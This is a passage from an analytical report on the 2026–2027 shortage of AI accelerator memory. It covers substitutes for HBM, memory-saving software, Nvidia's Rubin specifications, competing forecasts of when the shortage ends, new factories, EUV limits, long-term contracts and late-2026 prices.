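Some customers will accept a slow model, although Patel said nobody wants one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sold batch processing since 2024, at half the usual price for results within a day. Ma and Patterson also note that offline work doesn't need low latency. But these customers don't make the DDR5 accelerator competitive, because they can also be served by an HBM chip with a full memory, which is already cheap per token. In the example, the DDR5 chip loses by a factor of 14 even if every customer is willing to wait.

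Slower memory makes more sense when a chip has to store a lot of data but reads little of it for each token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?* (2026) cites one from Meta, Muse Spark Open 816B-A42B. Going by its name, the model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. At four bits per weight, it takes up 408 GB, too much for one Rubin, but each token needs only 21 GB of it.

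The DDR5 chip could hold this whole model and read the 21 GB for each token in about 21 milliseconds. A single user would get nearly 50 tokens a second, ignoring the KV cache, which is fast enough to be usable. That might satisfy a hospital or law firm with a private model and few users. The advantage disappears with many users, because different tokens use different experts and the chip has to read most of the 408 GB at every step, which takes 0.4 seconds. Large AI companies serve many users on each chip, so this exception doesn't cover most of the demand for accelerators.

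Patel also pointed out that GPUs often don't fill their memory, because arithmetic, networking or bandwidth limits them first. This weakens the case for a DDR5 chip with even more capacity, and means some HBM chips could do the same work with fewer layers in each stack.

### Accelerators with other kinds of memory

Some companies avoid DRAM by storing the model in static memory (SRAM) on the processor. Cerebras, which makes a single processor from a whole wafer, reports 44 GB of SRAM and 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth for its WSE-3, and Groq reported 230 MB and 80 TB/s for its first chip. By Patel's measure of bandwidth per wafer, the WSE-3 beats HBM several hundredfold, but the measure is useful only if the model fits in memory. The Meta model would need ten WSE-3 wafers or nearly 1,800 of Groq's first chips, before counting any KV cache.

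At the rough yields used earlier, a DRAM wafer provides enough HBM for three Rubins, or about 860 GB. That is 20 times the memory capacity of a WSE-3, which also takes a wafer of TSMC's advanced logic, though on an older process than N3. Ma and Patterson say that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of both Cerebras's and Groq's chips, and that both companies had to add external DRAM. According to Wccftech, Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform includes the Groq 3 LPU alongside HBM-based GPUs, so the LPU adds fast memory to these systems without replacing HBM.

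Nvidia designed Rubin CPX for prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis lists it with 128 GB of GDDR7 instead of HBM, 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 20 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, 60 percent of Rubin's 33.3 petaflops. If a data centre used CPX chips for prefill, it could keep its Rubins for decode and buy fewer of them. Tom's Hardware still listed CPX as part of the Vera Rubin platform in early 2026, when Nvidia shipped the platform's first samples to customers, but Nvidia has not reported CPX sales separately.

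LPDDR, the memory used in phones, offers more capacity per dollar than HBM. Qualcomm announced its AI200 in October 2025 with 768 GB of LPDDR per card but did not disclose the card's bandwidth. Its first announced customer, Humain of Saudi Arabia, planned to install 200 megawatts of AI200 and related systems from 2026, about 1 percent of the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States alone to add that year. LPDDR is also scarce. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia decided to halve the LPDDR5X on its next Vera Rubin modules because it expected the shortage to last through 2027. Accelerator makers that switched from HBM to LPDDR would compete for it with Nvidia, which uses it with its processors.

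High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is the only substitute discussed here that would use neither DRAM wafers nor much of TSMC's logic capacity. SanDisk proposed stacking flash dies, the kind used in solid-state drives, the way HBM stacks DRAM dies, and SK Hynix later joined the project. Ma and Patterson list an HBF stack at 512 GB with 1.6 TB/s of read bandwidth, compared with 48 GB and the same bandwidth for an HBM4 stack running at a fairly low speed. A chip with eight HBF stacks would hold 4 TB.

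Flash takes microseconds to respond to a read, compared with tens of nanoseconds for DRAM. If each read takes 5 microseconds, a stack needs about 2,000 reads of 4 KB in progress at all times, or 8 MB in total, to reach 1.6 TB/s. That is manageable for weights, which the chip reads in a known order, but hard for scattered data. *FlashAccel* (2026) lists the gap between peak and effective bandwidth among the main obstacles to HBF.

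Flash also wears out when a chip rewrites it, and decode adds to the KV cache at every token. Ma and Patterson would therefore keep the weights and rarely changed documents in flash and leave the active cache in DRAM. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, tested a more ambitious design in which flash handles both reads and writes. They found that this design could serve more users with fewer GPUs, but only if the flash matched HBM's read bandwidth and its endurance improved significantly.

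High-bandwidth flash (HBF) could not have relieved the shortage in 2026. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, had only reached version 0.7 of its specification for the HBF base die. Flash makers had also added almost no capacity in recent years, according to Patel, though falling phone and PC sales would free some of their existing capacity.

| Design | Memory | Bandwidth | Volume or status in 2026 |
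| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Rubin (HBM4) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | Nearly $20 billion of systems in one quarter |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (SRAM) | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | On sale; units not disclosed |
| Groq's first chip (SRAM) | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | In use; units not disclosed |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX (GDDR7) | 128 GB | 2 TB/s | Announced; sales not disclosed |
| Qualcomm AI200 (LPDDR) | 768 GB per card | Not disclosed | First customer planned 200 MW |
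| HBF, one stack | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s (reading) | Specification unfinished |

The substitutes' share of the market was probably small, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all used HBM in their main accelerators. There are too few unit figures to calculate the exact share.

### Software that saves memory

Software can reduce the need for HBM sooner than new hardware, because it works on chips that customers already own. Developers can store weights and caches with fewer bits per number, or design models that keep less information about each token. In the example of a full Rubin, halving each user's cache from 2 GB to 1 GB doubles the number of users without slowing any of them, so total output doubles. Halving the weights from 100 GB to 50 GB makes room for 25 more users, which raises output by 27 percent. Compressing the cache helps more because, with so many users, the caches take up nearly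 twice as much memory as the weights.

Another method moves caches out of HBM when nobody is using them. SemiAnalysis described this as common by August 2025, and Nvidia supplies software for it. A well-run system keeps active caches in HBM, less active ones in DDR5 and rarely used ones on solid-state drives. When a user returns, the GPU copies the cache back, which is usually faster than recomputing it. But the GPU still has to read active caches from HBM for each token, so this method saves HBM capacity without reducing the bandwidth that decode needs.

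It also increases demand for DDR5, although DDR5 takes fewer wafers per gigabyte than HBM. AI agents add to that demand, according to SemiAnalysis. They call tools and fetch documents so often that the repeated writing would wear out flash, so operators keep more of their caches in DDR5.

SemiAnalysis doubts that memory savings from software last. It argues that developers respond to larger memories with bigger models and longer contexts, and relax their memory-saving techniques until space runs out again. This fits the years when HBM per chip kept rising. It also suggests that developers could save memory in a shortage by bringing back the techniques they had relaxed. But cheaper tokens attract more use, so even a large saving per token may not reduce the number of chips customers want.

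### How much HBM each new GPU carries

Until 2026, Nvidia's roadmap pointed to much more HBM per GPU, and any savings from software or substitutes had to compete with that growth.

| GPU | HBM | Bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3 TB/s |
| Blackwell | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| Rubin Ultra, original plan | 1,024 GB | Not settled |

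Nvidia had already begun to increase the bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM before it changed its plans for Rubin Ultra. Rubin has the same memory capacity as Blackwell Ultra but 2.4 times the bandwidth.

Rubin's bandwidth still fell short of the original target. SemiAnalysis had expected the first shipments to deliver closer to 20 TB/s than 22. At the end of October, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia had quietly edited the specifications. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* gives the new figure as 19.2 TB/s, which works out at 9.4 gigabits a second per connection, down from 10.7. More of the memory makers' stacks should meet that lower requirement.

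Nvidia made a larger cut to its eight-GPU system, the HGX Rubin NVL8. The system's total memory fell from 2.3 to 2 TB and its bandwidth from 176 to 130 TB/s, which leaves each GPU with about 250 GB and 16 TB/s. Seven 36 GB stacks hold 252 GB, so Nvidia may be selling packages with one stack missing or switched off, but this is a guess. If so, Nvidia can sell GPUs it might otherwise have had to scrap.

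Nvidia may change its memory plan for Rubin Ultra, which is due in the second half of 2027. In March 2026 Nvidia was still showing it with 1 TB of HBM4E, about 3.6 times as much memory as Rubin, Tom's Hardware reported. By August, according to TrendForce, Nvidia was considering four options: HBM4E or HBM4, each in stacks of 12 or 8 layers. TrendForce said this was because memory makers would have too few wafers for HBM in 2027 and 12-layer HBM4E might not be ready in time. Several cloud companies were also considering using less HBM in their own chips.

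*Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* (Liu and Liu) first reported that Nvidia might use less memory than planned. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (Kwon, 2026) adds, citing that report, that Nvidia had tested at least three versions, some with only 192 or 256 GB, less than Rubin has. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company was moving towards 8-high stacks. Nvidia has not announced a final specification, but the fourfold increase is no longer a safe assumption.

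Rubin Ultra's memory may have been cut by less than the drop from 1 TB to 192 GB suggests. Eight 8-high stacks hold 192 GB with 3 GB dies and 256 GB with 4 GB dies, so the samples seem to have had eight stacks. The original Rubin Ultra had four processor dies per package, twice as many as Rubin, and presumably twice as many stacks. If the reported capacities cover only half of that package, the whole would hold 384 or 512 GB, still more than Rubin holds.

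Removing layers is an attractive way to save HBM because it barely reduces bandwidth. TrendForce says that Nvidia's first priority for Rubin Ultra is faster memory connections, ahead of the number of GPUs it can ship, and that any cut would probably be to the number of layers. HBM4E would allow 14 to 16 gigabits a second per connection, compared with 11 to 12 for improved HBM4. According to Nvidia, its custom version, NVHBM, moves the memory controller from the processor into the base die. TechRadar reports that Nvidia expects NVHBM to provide up to 30 percent more bandwidth than standard HBM4E.

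In the earlier example, an 8-high Rubin with 192 GB would serve 46 users at 100 tokens a second each. That is 4,600 tokens a second, or about 73 percent of the output of the 12-high version. The same number of DRAM dies would supply 50 percent more chips, so total output would rise by 10 percent. The gain could approach 50 percent if the chips shared one copy of the weights, because each chip would then have more memory left for users. Either way, Nvidia would need 50 percent more processor dies and packages to use the memory it saved, and TSMC was already short of both N3 wafers and packaging capacity.

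## How long memory may stay scarce

Memory will probably stay scarce through 2027, because few new factories can add DRAM wafers before the end of that year. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until the end of 2030, while others see a risk of a glut from 2028. When the shortage ends depends mostly on how fast AI demand grows, and a difference of five or ten percentage points a year can move the date by several years.

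### The forecasts

In August 2026 SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told reporters that nobody knew exactly when the shortage would end but that the company expected it to run through 2030, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of* (2026). Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) reported that the company gave the same year with its October results. A year earlier it had expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). Although the earlier forecast covered only HBM, the three-year shift in twelve months is a reason not to put much confidence in the 2030 date.

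TechInsights wrote in April that the DRAM shortage would last at least until late in the decade. Patel and colleagues expect this boom to be larger and longer than earlier ones. Micron's chief executive said in September that he could not see when the shortage would end (Ehsan, 2026, *Micron Blew Past Estimates and Says It Can't See When the Memory*). Samsung forecast a shortage until 2028 (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*).

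However, Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported in July that a rally in memory shares had stalled because investors feared oversupply. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, sees the risk of oversupply in 2028 and 2029, when all three big makers will have new capacity. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also names future overcapacity as a risk.

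The memory makers benefit from the longer forecasts, since a customer who expects a shortage until 2030 is more likely to sign a five-year contract. But they also know their own construction schedules better than anyone else.

A simple calculation shows why the dates differ so much. Suppose that at the end of 2027 customers want 20 percent more DRAM than the industry can make. Then

years until supply catches up = ln 1.2 ÷ ln[(1 + supply growth) ÷ (1 + demand growth)]

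The table assumes that new factories raise supply by 30 percent a year from 2028. Both the 20 and the 30 percent are illustrations.

| Annual growth in demand | Supply catches up |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | Early 2029 |
| 20% | Spring 2030 |
| 25% | 2032 |
| 30% or more | Never |

Nobody can forecast AI demand in 2029 to within ten percentage points, so competent analysts can disagree about whether that year will bring a shortage or a glut.

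### Whether demand will keep growing

Cloud companies' budgets are the usual evidence for growing demand. TrendForce forecast in August that their capital spending would rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), SK Hynix told investors in October that the 2027 increase would exceed 60 percent and that the power secured for data centres had more than doubled in a year.

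These budgets overstate growth in memory demand, because higher memory prices raise spending without increasing the number of bits bought. SK Hynix expects that the DRAM demand the industry can meet will grow by only about 25 percent in 2027.

In late November, TrendForce predicted that DRAM revenue would rise 69 percent in 2027, to $1.15 trillion (권, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*). Most of that increase would come from price rises that had already happened. According to TrendForce's quarterly figures, contract prices at the end of 2026 were about 27 percent above the year's average. If they stayed there throughout 2027 and the number of bits sold grew by 25 percent, revenue would rise by nearly 60 percent.

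The same November forecast describes the first clear weakness in demand. Some Chinese cloud companies had cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM, apart from what they had to buy under long-term contracts. They cut their orders for flash storage even more, citing a shortage of GPUs, high inventories and slow returns from AI. A cloud company that can't get GPUs has much less use for server memory and storage, so a GPU shortage can reduce demand for memory.

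North American companies quickly took the DRAM that the Chinese companies gave up, so buyers were still waiting. But the industry relies on a few customers. Dan Kim, chief strategy officer of TechInsights, estimates that the United States accounts for 97 percent of HBM demand in 2026 and will account for nearly 70 percent of all DRAM demand in 2030, as 박 reported. If two or three large American companies slowed their spending, other buyers could not make up for it.

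### New factories

Kim says expanding a chip plant takes three years or more, so few of the projects now under way can add wafers before late 2027. Several of the largest don't add wafers at all.

| Company and site | What it adds | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SK Hynix, M15X, South Korea | DRAM wafers, mainly for HBM4 | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix, first Yongin plant, South Korea | DRAM wafers | Ramp-up in 2027, more supply from 2028 |
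| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Construction began in August 2026 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM wafers, with 300,000 square feet of cleanroom | Meaningful output from the second half of 2027 |
| Samsung, Onyang, South Korea | Five HBM packaging lines, with 31,000 m² of cleanroom | June 2028 |
| Samsung and SK Hynix, south-western South Korea | Four memory plants costing 800 trillion won | Government aims to prepare the site within five years |
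| CXMT, Hefei and Shanghai | 100,000 DRAM wafers a month at each plant | No start date announced |

The date for M15X comes from SK Hynix's results statement, as reported in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). The table gives a wafer figure only for CXMT, so the total is hard to estimate.

Castellano points out that Samsung's $34 billion Onyang project will stack DRAM dies but not make them. It could therefore ease the HBM shortage but worsen the shortage of server and phone memory by drawing wafers away from ordinary memory.

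Micron plans about $25 billion of capital spending in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and more in the second, with most of the increase going to construction (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会*). Buildings add no memory until Micron installs tools in them, so this spending supports the forecast of scarcity through 2027. But once the buildings exist, the lack of cleanroom space that held back output in 2026 will matter much less, so memory makers will be able to respond to high prices faster in 2029 than they could in 2026.

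SK Hynix's investment policy could also lead it to overbuild. In October 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that the company aims to spend around 35 percent of its sales on capital investment, using a three-year average. SK Hynix's revenue was $78.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and 35 percent of that is $27 billion. Because of the averaging, the policy would allow spending to keep rising for a year or two after sales peaked.

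### Lithography machines as a later limit

In the March interview, Patel said ASML would be the biggest constraint on AI computing by 2030. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on N3 wafers and the newest DRAM. If ASML can't make enough machines, new cleanrooms could stand partly empty.

Patel's wafer counts for a gigawatt of Rubins give a rough idea of how many EUV machines this would take. If each of the 55,000 N3 wafers needs 20 EUV exposures and each of the 170,000 DRAM wafers needs five, the total is about 1.95 million exposures, 44 percent of them for DRAM. A machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year can do 800,000, so adding a gigawatt a year would require about 2.4 machines. The exposure counts and machine speed are assumptions, but the calculation shows that processor and memory production would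 compete for the same equipment.

A shortage of EUV machines is a good reason to expect AI chips to stay scarce but a weaker reason to expect the same of memory, because it would probably limit processor production more. Micron makes its HBM4 on a process that doesn't use EUV, and CXMT, which export controls prevent from buying EUV machines, makes DDR5 without them. DRAM makers can use older machines if they accept more steps and lower density, but TSMC has no practical way to do this for N3 and its successors. If processors became the tighter limit, accelerator makers would need less HBM.

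### How earlier shortages ended

Patel and colleagues describe four earlier booms, each of which began when demand jumped after a period of low investment.

| Boom | Source of demand | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1993–94 | Windows PCs, with DRAM per PC rising from 1–2 MB to 4–8 MB | Oversupply by 1995–96, with price falls of more than 60% |
| 2009–10 | Smartphones and early cloud data centres | One DDR3 contract price fell 46% by November 2010 |
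| 2017–18 | Server upgrades | Oversupply in late 2018 and 2019 |
| 2020–21 | Pandemic demand for PCs and servers | Prices peaked in 2021 |

These booms usually peaked within one or two years. Prices began to surge in late 2025, so if the current boom follows the same pattern, it will peak by the end of 2027.

Patel and colleagues argue that supply now responds more slowly because new processes add less density and there are fewer manufacturers. The first reason is sound, but the second is less convincing because the same three companies dominated DRAM in 2018 and still overbuilt. Higher margins also give them more reason to build now. Micron's gross margin reached 87 percent in the quarter to early September 2026, compared with well above 50 percent for leading suppliers in the 1990s boom.

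Kwak expects a milder downturn for a different reason. He says AI memory is becoming partly or fully customised, so makers build it for particular customers and are less likely to produce a large surplus. This may be true of HBM, but HBM takes only about a fifth of DRAM wafers, and most of the rest go into standard products.

A fall in HBM demand would also free wafers for ordinary DRAM, so the trade ratio that worsens the shortage while HBM production grows would worsen a glut if it shrank. If HBM takes 30 percent of wafers in 2027 and weaker demand then cuts that to 20 percent, the share left for ordinary DRAM rises from 70 to 80 percent. That would increase the supply of ordinary DRAM by 14 percent without any new factories, just as AI demand was falling.

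### Double orders and long contracts

SK Hynix says that customers want more than twice as much memory as it can supply. The true gap is probably smaller, because customers may be placing the same order with several suppliers. Patel and colleagues say that suppliers struggled during the pandemic to distinguish such double and triple orders from real demand. If each customer asked all three big makers for everything it needed, a company with a third of the market would receive requests for three times its output, even if total supply matched total demand.

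Contracts are better evidence of future demand, because few companies would put down large deposits for memory they didn't expect to need. Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements usually last five years, keep prices within an agreed range and include deposits. By the end of September, Micron had 26 binding purchase agreements, up from 16 in June. It had about $150 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, and customers had made financial commitments of $32 billion, mostly as cash deposits.

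SK Hynix also says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, but that claim includes volumes still under negotiation. The company considers those deals very likely to close, though customers can still withdraw until they do.

Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, argues that such contracts are replacing the old cycle of boom and bust, at least for now. They protect the makers' income, but they can't prevent oversupply. If customers have agreed to buy 50 units and their total need falls from 100 to 80, their purchases outside the contracts fall from 50 to 30. A 20 percent fall in total demand becomes a 40 percent fall in uncontracted demand. The Chinese cloud companies did much the same on a smaller scale in late 2026, when they kept their contracted server DRAM and cut the rest.

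### More memory without new factories

Denser processes will add a good deal of memory in 2027. SK Hynix plans a rapid shift to its 1c process, and Samsung's 1c process gives about 70 percent more bits per wafer than its 1a. Yields usually improve during such a shift, and Patel and colleagues note that companies keep upgrading when demand weakens, which has made past gluts worse.

A glut in 2027 would require manufacturers to upgrade their processes extraordinarily fast. If wafer starts grow by 7 percent and HBM's share of them rises from 22 to 30 percent, then for total bits to grow by 25 percent, the average wafer's output has to rise by about 25 percent before counting the loss to HBM. The industry could achieve that by moving a little over a third of all its wafers from a process like 1a to one like 1c in a single year. Even then, supply would only keep up with SK Hynix's forecast. The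 company also warns that more investment and factories don't necessarily mean more supply, because its products need more processing and each new generation adds fewer bits.

Shorter HBM stacks might reduce demand, but SK Hynix expects customers to put the memory they save into more accelerators. Larger dies also make up for some of the missing layers. An 8-high stack of 4 GB dies holds 32 GB, only 11 percent less than a 12-high stack of 3 GB dies.

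Chinese expansion is a more serious threat to prices, at least for ordinary DRAM. CXMT was processing about 240,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and its share of the world DRAM market rose from 4 percent in mid-2025 to 10 percent by September 2026. The plants planned for Hefei and Shanghai would add 200,000 wafers a month. TrendForce's estimates of TSV capacity and HBM's share of wafers imply a world total of very roughly 2.2 million wafers a month, so the new plants would add about 9 percent. HBM would take about the same amount of capacity from ordinary DRAM if its share of wafers rose from 22 to 30 percent.

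CXMT gets fewer bits from each wafer than the leading makers, and Kim says it has practically no sales in North America. It can still affect the world market by supplying Chinese phone and PC makers, which would leave more Korean memory for other buyers. Its effect on HBM supply will be smaller for some years. CXMT had begun only low-volume trial production of HBM3E by September 2026, and Choi Jeong-dong of TechInsights expects most of its new capacity to go to ordinary memory.

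### Prices and shares at the end of 2026

DRAM prices were still rising in November 2026. TrendForce expects quarterly increases to shrink from 10–15 percent at the end of 2026 to 0–5 percent in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, its quarterly forecasts for 2027 would put prices 8 to 31 percent higher at the end of that year than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects smaller increases and stable prices from about the middle of 2027, so neither forecast implies a return to cheap memory.

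Some of the scarcity may also be deliberate. In late October Han reported that manufacturers were still restricting shipments, even as price increases slowed. If they were holding memory back, they could release it faster than they could build a factory.

Spot prices, the prices for immediate delivery, had begun to slip. On 27 November a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, down 0.7 percent from the previous trading session. That was $3.77 a gigabit, still roughly 15 to 55 percent above the contract price implied by the June server-module price and later reported increases. Spot prices usually fall below contract prices in a glut.

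Flash memory shows how quickly forecasts can change. At the start of October, TrendForce expected flash contract prices to rise 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). By late November, TrendForce had lowered that forecast to 8 to 13 percent and predicted that prices would fall from the first quarter of 2027. DRAM is in a stronger position because HBM keeps taking wafers from ordinary DRAM but not from flash. But before October, probably few flash buyers expected the flash shortage to end within months.

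Chip shares fell much further than memory prices. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the heavy selling in early November to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible political limits on data centres.

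This is weak evidence about memory supply. A share price reflects expected profits over many years, so it can fall because investors now expect a glut in 2029, even if they are certain that memory will be scarce in 2027. Patel and colleagues observe that memory shares usually turn well before profits do. Investors can also be early or wrong. DRAM contract prices kept rising for months after the rally stalled in July. SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9 percent on the day of its October results, in the middle of the two-month fall.

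Falling share prices could still reduce demand by making it harder for AI companies to raise money. Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy for Samsung's chip division, played down that risk in November. He said specialised AI cloud companies, some of which were short of money, made up only about 8 percent of the market.
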